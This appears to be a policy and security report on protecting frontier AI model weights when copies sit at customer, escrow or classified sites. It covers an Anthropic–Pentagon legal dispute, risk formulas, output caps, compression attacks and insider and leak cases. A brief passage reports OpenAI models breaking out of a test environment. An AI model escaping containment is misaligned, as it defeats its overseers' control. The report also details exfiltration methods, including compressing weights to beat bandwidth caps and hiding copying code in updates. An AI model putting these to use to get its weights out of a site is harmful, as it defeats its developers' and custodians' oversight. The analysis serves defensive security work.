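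Judge Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she read the word as covering only acts meant to subvert and deceive. She did not think Congress aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

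Anthropic and the majority can both be right about the technology. Anthropic could not change the copy that the Pentagon already had, but it would decide how the next one behaved. Testing before deployment reduces Anthropic's control over the next copy but does not remove it. Testers who give both versions the same few thousand requests will probably notice if the new one refuses requests that the old one answered, but they are much less likely to find a hidden trigger. The same problem applies equally to every proprietary model the Pentagon has since arranged to use, so excluding Anthropic left other suppliers with the same control.

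Using several suppliers addresses that risk better, and the Pentagon did this too. On the day it announced the May agreements, Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, points out that the Pentagon could also have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA was using Mythos despite the ban.

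A copy of the weights stays frozen at the version delivered, which matters more the longer the customer needs it. A bank that needs a model to get through 90 days can manage with a frozen version. A military that expects to rely on a model for years needs successors, and having the current weights doesn't entitle it to them. Its contract therefore has to settle who may retrain the model and whether the military may keep running an old version while it tests or disputes a new one.

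Anthropic won a parallel case in California over a separate designation made under a narrower law. It obtained a preliminary injunction in March, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the appeals court, and on 27 August the California court set that designation aside. The judge described the government's evidence as "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the result under the narrower law but held that the 2018 Act reaches further, so the designation under that Act survived.

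On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The designation stands until the court acts on the petition, which was still pending on 20 November. On that date Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

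### What a classified enclave gains and loses

The strongest argument for an enclave is that it protects against theft by outsiders. Before giving people access, a government can investigate their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct more thoroughly than most companies can, although cleared staff have leaked secrets. The air gap blocks remote theft, and guards and bans on personal devices make it harder to carry a drive out. The air gap also limits what a misbehaving model can reach, which matters more since OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. However, a model in an enclave may be able to reach secret data.

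These measures resemble parts of RAND's SL5 benchmark, but SL5 also requires eight independent layers of security, which an agency doesn't get by classifying a network. The developer also keeps its own copies, so a thief who finds the enclave too difficult can try to steal the weights from the developer instead.

A classified network gives the developer little protection against the government that runs it. Administrators who can read the weights could train away some of the model's refusals, and the developer might never find out. Hosting in a cloud provider's classified region lowers this risk, because the provider's staff control the agency's access to the weight files. On a government machine such as Venado, the developer has to rely on its contract, its researchers with security clearances and whatever protection the hardware offers.

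In an enclave, the agency keeps the logs and takes over the developer's job of watching for misuse. This works well enough against a dishonest employee, whom the agency also wants to catch, but badly against misuse by the agency itself, which is what worried Anthropic and Google's employees.

The harm from a slow update depends on the fault it fixes. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 during the 19-day suspension in June. Under the imaginary agency's full procedure, that filter would have taken another 31 days to reach a classified copy. Closing a way around the safeguards is less urgent where every user has a clearance and outsiders cannot send requests. But if a fault shows one user another user's secret documents, fixing it is more urgent there than on a public service, and the agency may have to switch the model off until the correction arrives. It therefore needs a fallback inside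 the enclave as well.

Outside researchers cannot test a classified installation or publish its failures, and the public may never learn of a theft of the weights. Senator Warren's office complained in its July *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" against misuse. Congressional committees and inspectors general can examine classified programmes, but they have to know what to ask for.

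The developer's cleared staff are closer to the work, but the law may forbid them from telling uncleared colleagues what they see. An engineer at Los Alamos could discover that a model gives dangerous advice about plutonium and be unable to describe the fault to the team that trained it. Before delivery, the agency and the developer should agree on who can turn such a finding into an unclassified report, and how quickly.

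## Estimating how each added site changes the risk of theft

Each copy of the weights held in a bank's data centre, an escrow agent's vault or a classified network gives thieves another place to try to steal them. Simple probability shows how these risks combine, but nobody yet knows how large the risk at each site is.

### The chance of losing at least one copy

A thief needs only one copy, so what matters is the chance that at least one site loses the weights in a given year. The easiest way to find it is to start with the chance that every site keeps them. If site i has a chance pᵢ of losing the weights, it keeps them with a chance of 1 − pᵢ. Suppose the risks are independent, meaning that a theft at one site makes a theft at another neither more nor less likely. Multiplying the sites' chances of keeping the weights and subtracting the result from 1 then gives

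P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ),

where Π stands for multiplication over all the sites.

The percentages in the following examples are invented for illustration. Suppose a developer keeps its weights at two sites, each with a 1% chance of theft a year. The chance that both stay safe for a year is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the chance of a theft is about 2%. The developer then lets ten customers host copies, each with a 2% chance of theft a year. The chance that all twelve sites stay safe is now 0.9801 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.80, so the chance of a theft rises to about 20% a year. If the model stays worth stealing for three years, the chance of a theft over that period is about 49%.

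Few developers start with only two sites. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that inference has to run on rented processors, in shared data centres and in many different places. Another site adds nearly as many percentage points of risk for a developer with many sites as for one with two, though the proportional increase is much smaller. If a developer has 40 sites with a 0.5% risk each, its chance of a theft is 18.2%. Adding a customer's site with a 2% risk raises that to 19.8%, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. The same site would add 2 points for the developer with two sites.

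### Shared flaws and weak sites

Sites that use the same processors or the same login service can all fall to one flaw. When attackers got into the identity-management company Okta in 2022, they gained access to 366 companies, according to RAND. If s is the yearly chance that thieves exploit a flaw that opens every site at once, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − s)Π(1 − pᵢ).

If s is 1%, the risk for the two original sites rises from 2% to 3%, and the risk for all twelve rises from about 20% to 20.7%. Closing the customers' sites would not remove that 1%.

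A shared flaw lowers the chance of at least one theft if it accounts for part of each site's 2% risk instead of adding to it. Ten customer sites with independent 2% risks have an 18% chance of at least one theft. If 1.5 points of each site's 2% come from one common flaw, the chance falls to 6.4%, because thieves who exploit that flaw at ten sites get the same weights ten times. An estimate that assumes independence can therefore be too high. The shared flaw is still bad for continuity, since every site may have to shut down until someone fixes it.

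Buying from several suppliers helps against shared flaws only if a thief has to defeat more than one product. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires encryptors from two different suppliers, one after the other, on each network link between facilities, so a thief must break both. If half the sites used one product and half used the other, a flaw in either would expose the weights. Splitting the sites this way is better for continuity, though, because half of them would keep running if one product failed.

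One weak site can add more risk than all the others combined. If the developer with two sites that each have a 1% risk of theft adds a customer's site with a 15% risk, the total risk is 16.7%. Making both of its own sites perfectly secure would only lower the total to 15%, whereas reducing the risk at the customer's site to 1% would lower it to 3%. Weak copies are often in ordinary places. RAND cites the theft of a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel.

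The formula also treats each site's risk as fixed, but a state that wants the weights can compare all the sites and attack the easiest. A weak site may therefore attract attempts that would have failed elsewhere. If the attacker gets only one attempt, the overall risk is close to the risk at the weakest site, and adding a site as strong as the existing ones increases it little. An attacker who can keep trying may succeed at any of the sites, so each one adds to the overall risk.

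### What the extra copies buy

A user loses service only if every usable copy stops. A copy is usable only if the user also has the key, the machines and the right to run it. If copy i is out of action for a fraction fᵢ of the time and the failures are independent, the user has no service for a fraction

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ.

If two copies are each down 2% of the time (about a week a year), they are both down at once 0.04% of the time (about three and a half hours a year).

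Now suppose there is also a 1% chance at any moment that a single government order has stopped both. The user then has no service for 1% + 99% × 0.04% = 1.04% of the time, or nearly four days a year. The table extends this example to more copies, each with a 2% risk of theft a year.

| Copies | Chance of a theft in a year | Time without service, independent failures only | Time without service, with a 1% chance of a common order |
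|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2% | 2.98% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% | 1.00% |
| 5 | 9.6% | Practically none | 1.00% |

The second copy is valuable, but the third raises the chance of a theft by nearly two percentage points and saves the user only about three and a half hours without service a year. Adding an open-weight model that the order doesn't cover would reduce outages much more. Even if that model were down 2% of the time, adding it to the first two copies would cut the time without service to about 0.02%, with no added risk of theft.

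A customer deciding alone would probably ask for too many copies, because the customer benefits from continuity of service while the developer and the public bear most of the harm from a theft.

### Limiting how fast weights can leave

A thief who breaks into a server still has to get the weights out. Over a network, the time this takes is the file size divided by the connection speed. One terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about nine days at 10 megabits a second, or about 22 hours if the thief can compress the file tenfold. A security team that reviews unusual traffic once a week might catch the nine-day transfer but miss the 22-hour one.

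The defender can limit how fast data leaves a data centre. If only ten gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than ten gigabytes over its network, whatever technique they used, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains. Anthropic uses such limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

One option in RAND's SL3 benchmark lets researchers run their own code on the weights if the total output stays below about 1% of the weights' size a year. The SL4 benchmark limits the combined output of all connections to around 5% a year and calls for enforcing that limit in hardware, for example with low-capacity cables. For a one-terabyte model, 5% is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12.7 kilobits a second. Copying out the full file at that rate would take 20 years. RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten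 times smaller than the actual size, because a thief might compress them or need only part of them. That would cut the time to two years or less.

A site that serves one customer can probably work within such a cap. The imaginary bank's essential work produces 30 million output tokens a day, which at roughly four bytes each comes to 44 gigabytes a year, just under the limit. All of its work would produce 73 gigabytes, so the site would have to compress the text first. Text compresses well, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that weights are generally harder to compress, so compressing the answers lets the defender tighten the cap. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the site. A public service with millions of users sends out far too much text for a 5% cap, so in this one respect a small local copy can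 be easier to protect than the developer's own servers.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats the cap as the barrier that still holds when nobody notices the attempted theft. It assumes that the weights are much larger than the output the site has to send, and calls for other controls where they are not. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends one such control, which is to let a message out only if it answers an incoming request. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe hardware for such a cap, in which 128 chips have fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside, enough for text but not for training a model jointly with other sites. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

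### How far compression weakens the limit

The protection a cap gives depends on how far a thief can compress a model and still have it work. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small open-weight Qwen2 models, with about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ordinary compression has to produce a model that still runs efficiently. The researchers dropped that requirement because a thief could expand the file afterwards and repair the damage with further training. They compressed each model to three sizes, retrained each version briefly and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

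| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than the 16-bit original | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost 1.6 points when compressed to a fourteenth of its size, while the larger one lost 22 points under milder compression. The researchers retrained the larger model on only a twentieth as much text, so it is hard to tell whether its size or the shorter retraining caused the difference. At its two milder settings, the new method did about as well as a standard one, which scored 65.6 and 60.3.

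These results don't support the paper's broader claim that attackers could compress models 16 to 100 times with minimal trade-offs. For its largest figure, a 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, the study measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the model could still answer questions. The possible reduction also depends on the file's original precision. The one-terabyte file in the earlier examples already uses 8 bits per parameter, so reducing it to 1.15 bits would make it only seven times smaller. Tenfold compression is a sensible planning assumption, but the study did not test it on a frontier model.

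Brown and colleagues also estimated how compression changes a thief's chance of success. They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, a thief already inside the server, and a 0.1% chance each day that the defender notices. If the daily chance of detection is d, the thief's chance of completing a transfer that takes T days is (1 − d)ᵀ. Suppose 32-fold compression cuts a transfer from 320 days to 10. The thief's chance of success then rises from 73% to 99% if the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, and from practically zero to 60% if it is 5%.

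When monitoring is as poor as the study assumes, the thief usually succeeds even without compression. A cap on output gives the defender time, which helps only if someone is watching the traffic. The researchers acknowledge that the right detection figure depends heavily on the circumstances, and their model doesn't account for the possibility that moving more data makes a thief easier to notice.

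The kind of output matters even more than compression. By the study's estimates, a user who gets an image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video a day receives about 38,500 times as much data as one who gets ten pages of text. A customer that needs only text should therefore have a site that can send only text.

The researchers considered several defences besides limits on uploads:

- **Making the weights harder to compress.** Extra training achieved this, but only by 3 to 10%.
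- **Rearranging the weights continually.** Pieces copied at different times should then not fit together. The researchers found a way round the version they tested.
- **Adding a forensic watermark.** This is a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

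Watermarking suits outside copies particularly well. If the developer marks each custodian's copy differently, anyone who recovers a stolen model can tell which site lost it. The mark cannot prevent theft, but it gives each custodian a reason to be careful.

### Removal by hand and RAND's 38 routes

The study left out thieves who are physically present, and a network cap doesn't stop them. Someone who takes ten minutes to carry a one-terabyte drive to the car park moves data at about 13 gigabits a second, roughly a million times faster than the SL4 cap allows. To prevent this, the site has to stop people from copying the weights onto a drive or from leaving with one. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes removing or sealing USB ports and banning devices near the machines, and its SL5 benchmark includes supervising everyone who enters.

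Caps also mean some deliveries must be made by hand. If the developer's site may send out only a small fraction of the weights each year, it cannot send a customer a new version over the network. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires encrypted physical media for such transfers between the sites it protects. Each update to a customer's copy would then put another drive in transit.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, and all of them already threaten the developer. Placing a copy at a customer's site gives thieves another chance to use the 14 that depend most on a particular copy, building or group of people, and it makes several others easier.

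| Routes on RAND's list | What a customer's site adds |
|---|---|
| Less secure additional copies | The copy itself |
| Vendors with access to information | The custodian and the firms that maintain its machines |
| Physical access (seven routes, from planted devices to military takeover) | Another building, with its own guards, cleaners and host government |
| Human intelligence (five routes, including bribery, extortion and planted job candidates) | More people to approach, and an organisation with its own investors and partners |
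| Software flaws and stolen passwords | More machines to update and more accounts to protect |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | Another isolated network that may not stay isolated |

RAND gives real cases for most of these. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed keystroke recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London. Robbers broke into a Chicago data centre for the fourth time in two years. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers entered data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

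Air gaps are also not always complete. Many secret and top-secret networks automatically test whether they can communicate with the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred on such networks about 300 times a year.

### Few sites or many

RAND recommends keeping weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. Its SL3 benchmark requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy, and allows no more than 20 people to make copies. Limiting the number of locations comes first because most other controls depend on knowing where the weights are.

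The need for skilled staff is another reason to keep the weights at fewer sites. The SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger. Ten customers hosting their own copies would need ten such teams, and there may not be enough skilled people to staff them. Scher and Thiergart add that if the weights never leave a closely monitored data centre, an overseer can keep track of every running copy.

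People who need resilience reply that concentration creates a single point of failure. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites the June order, which cut customers off on the major cloud platforms at once, and a July statement in which Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and other companies warned against concentrating AI capability in a few closed models. Several signatories publish open-weight models or sell the hardware to run them, and the leading closed-model developers did not sign. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that defenders who run open-weight models on their own machines depend less on a few closed providers.

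The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The June order stopped two models in many places at once, so more sites under the same supplier would not have helped. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend much the same fallbacks as the bank chose, a second supplier and an open-weight model. Neither fallback adds a copy of secret weights. They want users to store the open weights locally, because a government can close a download site as easily as an online service. In July, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

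The disagreement is real for tasks that require a frontier model. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model that outscored its open-weight predecessors at developing exploits for software flaws. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it achieved the most serious kind of exploit on none of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. A bank that needs that ability to defend itself has a reason to want a proprietary copy nearby, but ten banks could share one well-guarded site. If each site had a 2% risk of theft a year, ten separate sites would raise the chance of at least one theft to 18%.

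Stricter security at a backup site may make it less reliable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists availability as an objective, but RAND's SL5 benchmark gives security much higher priority. Under that benchmark, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose an urgent fault. A customer that wants both SL5 protection and quick repairs will probably need a separate fallback for when the protected copy is down.

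### Inputs that nobody can yet measure

The most important unknown is the yearly chance of theft at a single site. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025, although people have leaked weights that developers gave them. Even a year with no thefts would be weak evidence about the true rate, because if 100 sites each had a 3% risk, there would still be about a 5% chance of no thefts that year. Thefts may also have gone undetected or unreported. RAND says most sophisticated intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many national security experts told its researchers that most of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

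RAND's scores for the 38 routes cannot fill this gap. Each score, from 1 to 5, is a rough average of experts' opinions on whether a single operation could carry out one step of a theft against an ordinary technology company with basic security. Converting a 3 into a percentage would imply false precision.

Developers publish little that would help estimate this risk. Stelling and colleagues gave one developer's framework no marks for quantitative containment thresholds because it promised only to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state actors and, eventually, for states. Outsiders also lack an agreed way to check developers' security. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing auditing protocols for AI companies and systems seventh among the field's most important priorities.

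The other inputs are no more certain. Nobody knows how much of the risk at different sites comes from flaws the sites share, how much a frontier model can be shrunk and still be worth stealing, or how much harm a theft would do. The estimated chance of another government order is based largely on what happened in June.

An assessor can still try a range of values. If the new site's risk is between 0.1% and 5% a year, adding it to the developer's two original sites gives a total annual risk between 2.1% and 6.9%. The uncertainty matters only if the decision would differ between those totals, in which case the developer can test the site before sending any weights. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes automated and manual attempts to remove weights, and a hired team could make the same attempts with a dummy file the same size as the weights. Ten failed attempts would reveal little about how the site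 would fare against a foreign intelligence agency, but one unnoticed success would be a good reason to keep the weights elsewhere.

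## Judging the danger from insiders and authorised recipients

Nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance of theft at a site, but past cases give some idea of who takes secrets and how. An insider is someone who could misuse legitimate access to a system. An authorised recipient is a person or organisation that the developer has deliberately given the weights. The two best-known leaks of a developer's weights followed a controlled release to authorised recipients. The known insiders at AI companies took, or allegedly sought, secrets other than weights.

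### The public record of weight theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights in December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. A smaller incident in October 2022 arguably should be counted, however. Intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and images, in a breach the company acknowledged, and copies of its image model soon circulated on file-sharing networks. NovelAI had built the model from Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so the thieves gained much less than they would have from a frontier model.

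Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is easy to mistake for weight theft. It copies some of a model's abilities without requiring access to the weights, so securing the weights file does not prevent it. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six AI firms based in China had used distillation on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A local copy could make distillation harder to detect, because the developer may no longer see the requests.

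Outsiders also used Mythos when Anthropic had released it only to selected companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. techyes.pages.dev's *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026) relays Bloomberg's explanation that the group guessed the model's online address from details exposed in a breach at Mercor, a company that makes AI training data, and that one member already had access through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The group could send requests to Mythos, but neither article reports that they obtained its weights.

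The lack of confirmed thefts offers limited reassurance, because thefts don't usually become public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nobody finds it missing. A state or company that wants to use a stolen model also has good reason to keep quiet about it. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone posted the files publicly, but a recipient who had sold a copy privately might never have been noticed.

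Companies may also keep breaches quiet. Hackers got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of the breach only from press reports the following year, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that no law in force requires developers to tell the public when an AI model escapes from a test environment, so a company's silence is weak evidence that none has escaped. California requires companies to disclose breaches of personal information, but the theft of a weight file would not ordinarily trigger that requirement.

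The record also comes almost entirely from years when developers kept their best models on machines that they or their cloud providers ran. Claude became available on customers' premises only in December 2026. Several years without a known theft from developers' own sites are poor evidence about the risk at customers' sites, which held almost no such models during those years.

### Two leaks after controlled releases

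Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers under a noncommercial licence and judged applications case by case. Approved applicants downloaded readable files to their own machines. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and people spread them through BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer file-sharing system. Nobody has publicly established who leaked them, although an approved applicant is the most likely source.

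Meta asked websites to remove the files but could not recall the copies. Within days a programmer had published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. In June two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking how the company had assessed the risks before releasing the model. In July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

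The leak probably did little harm, partly because LLaMA was not the best model of its time. OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks later. But the same method of release would have been just as likely to leak a more dangerous model. If Meta had approved 1,000 people, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on, the chance that at least one would do so would have been about 63%.

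Mistral had given its model to far fewer people. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's best commercial model. Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had made the model by training Llama 2 further, and had supplied it to selected customers while developing a better one.

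The leaked copy was compressed, and users soon expanded it into a form they could train further. Mensch also said that it carried a watermark, but did not say whether this had helped to identify the customer. He did not demand the copy's removal, and suggested on the model's page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral. The company could be relaxed about the leak because it released a stronger model, Mistral Large, the next month, and so had less to lose than a developer whose newest model had leaked.

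Both developers had handed over files that the recipient could read and copy. The leaks are therefore weak evidence about an encrypted escrow deposit, or about an AI Factory that the customer's engineers cannot log in to. They are most relevant to self-hosted licences like those Mistral and Cohere sell today. The Mistral case also shows that a contract with a trustworthy customer is not enough, because any employee who can open the file can leak it.

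### Insiders at AI companies

The best-documented insider is Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019 to work on its AI data centres. Google already had many of the controls a careful custodian would want. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2024), Google used guards, cameras and badge-controlled floors, and its software logged employees' file transfers. Google also compared each person's login location with the door where they had last scanned a badge, and a mismatch raised an alert.

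Ding evaded these controls with simple methods. Prosecutors alleged that he copied text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this from May 2022 to May 2023 and took more than 500 files. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he appeared to be at work.

Google noticed a further upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. Staff then searched his network history and discovered the earlier uploads, more than 19 months after the first one.

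In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. He had stolen more than 2,000 pages on the chips, networking and software of Google's AI data centres, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The stolen material did not include model weights. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The trade-secret convictions stood, and the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's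 *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that only staff whose work related to the secrets could reach them, but Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents in the case (Poritz, 2026, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*). If the lawyers were right, Google's monitoring had to pick out one dishonest reader among all those employees. A custodian should therefore count the people who can actually open the weights, whatever the written policy is.

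Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a research company in the Los Angeles area, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and received a 46-month prison sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He had transferred more than 3,600 files, some on technology for detecting missile launches, to personal storage devices. A limit on network traffic would not have prevented this.

The accusations against an engineer at xAI remain unproven. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, xAI alleged that he took secrets about Grok to bring to OpenAI and admitted this in writing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI also sued OpenAI, but a judge dismissed that case for good in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced him to reveal anything, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against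 OpenAI* (2026). The ruling did not settle whether the engineer took anything. Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* refers to an FBI criminal investigation of him.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of trying to record private conversations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's staff found a recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room, about two days after someone installed it. The room had no camera, so OpenAI added one. The new camera filmed the engineer looking behind the television, according to the criminal complaint summarised in Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026). He had no permission to enter the room. OpenAI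 found no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, code or customer data. He remained in custody that month, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*, and no court has found him guilty.

Developers' safeguards may partly explain why the insiders in these cases did not take weights, since Ding could not have pasted a terabyte of them into Notes. But he was also trying to build a data-centre business, for which Google's designs were more useful than a model that newer ones would soon overtake. A thief who wanted to run a dangerous model immediately would have more reason to take the weights, so these cases do not show that the safeguards would deter one.

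### What security clearance does and doesn't prevent

Hiring only people with security clearances, as some custodians will propose, would probably make theft less likely. The great majority of the millions of Americans who have held a clearance have never leaked anything, but two convictions show the limits of clearance as a safeguard.

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had a top-secret clearance, even though his school had once suspended him over remarks about weapons. From 2022 he posted classified material on Discord, a chat service, first typing it out and later photographing printed pages. An Air Force investigation found that colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his work, and that some had failed to report everything they knew. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents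 had spread across the internet. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

Harold Martin worked for a series of government contractors, including at the NSA, and took secret material home for about two decades. In 2016 the FBI searched his property and seized devices holding roughly 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping national defence information and was sentenced to nine years in prison. Prosecutors never charged him with passing anything on.

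Teixeira's methods would not have worked on model weights, which nobody can type out or photograph. Martin's might have, because 50 terabytes is enough for fifty copies of a one-terabyte model. Both men had passed their background checks, and the systems that should have caught them afterwards were slow. A check before hiring cannot reveal later debts, grievances or approaches from foreign intelligence services.

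Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government vetting programmes. That would help an American developer more than a bank in Vienna or São Paulo, whose staff the US government has little reason to investigate. Bengio and colleagues add that developers cannot see governments' classified intelligence about threats.

Reducing the number of people with access may help more than vetting them better. Suppose 30 people at a site can reach the weights, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of taking them in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 3%. Better vetting that halved each person's risk would lower that chance to about 1.5%, while cutting the group to ten would lower it to about 1%.

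### The people a customer's site adds

A customer's site brings new people within reach of the weights, and each group needs a different main safeguard.

| People | How they might take the weights | Main safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Log in to a machine that holds decrypted weights and copy them | No interactive access | Someone hides copying code in a software update |
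| Hardware technicians | Remove a drive, or attach a device to a running machine | Separated keys | The weights are still readable in the running machine's memory |
| Contractors | Misuse temporary access | Two-person approval | The second person colludes or approves without checking |
| Cloud operator's staff | Use management systems that reach many sites | Logging that the operator cannot alter | Nobody reads the log until the weights have gone |

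Administrators usually repair a machine by typing commands on it, which also lets them copy files. A rule of no interactive access stops them from typing commands but still lets them restart the machine or install software that other people have reviewed and signed. Someone in Teixeira's job could then keep the system running without reading what is on it. But the people who write and sign the software become more dangerous, because a few extra lines of code could send the weights out slowly, disguised as ordinary answers. Many sites also keep an emergency login for faults that a restart won't fix, and a dishonest administrator could cause such a fault on purpose.

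Technicians need physical access to the machines, and failed drives have to leave the building. The custodian can destroy those drives on site first, and a stolen drive is useless if another organisation holds the encryption key. While the model is running, the custodian has to rely on escorts, sealed ports and hardware designed to hide the weights from anyone handling it.

Contractors change often, so a custodian may know little about them. It can require an employee to approve each task and watch the contractor do it, and it can end the contractor's access on a fixed date, but the contractor will still know how the site works. The group that got into Mythos used details exposed in another company's breach as well as the access one member had as a contractor, so a custodian has to change addresses and passwords as well as close accounts.

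A cloud operator's engineers may manage many sites remotely, so they never pass the guards at the customer's site. The machines can send each log entry to the developer and the customer immediately, so that the operator's staff cannot later erase it. But in the Ding case, Google's logs let investigators reconstruct a year of uploads without having stopped any of them. An alert is useful only if someone sees it and can break the connection before the transfer ends. An engineer who can change the software that produces the logs may also be able to keep an action out of them.

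Two-person approval is worth requiring for any action that could copy weights, whichever group the person belongs to. The NSA introduced a two-person rule for its administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered some of its systems, took a large number of files in 2013. Such a rule protects only the actions it covers, and Martin, another contractor there, kept taking material home despite it.

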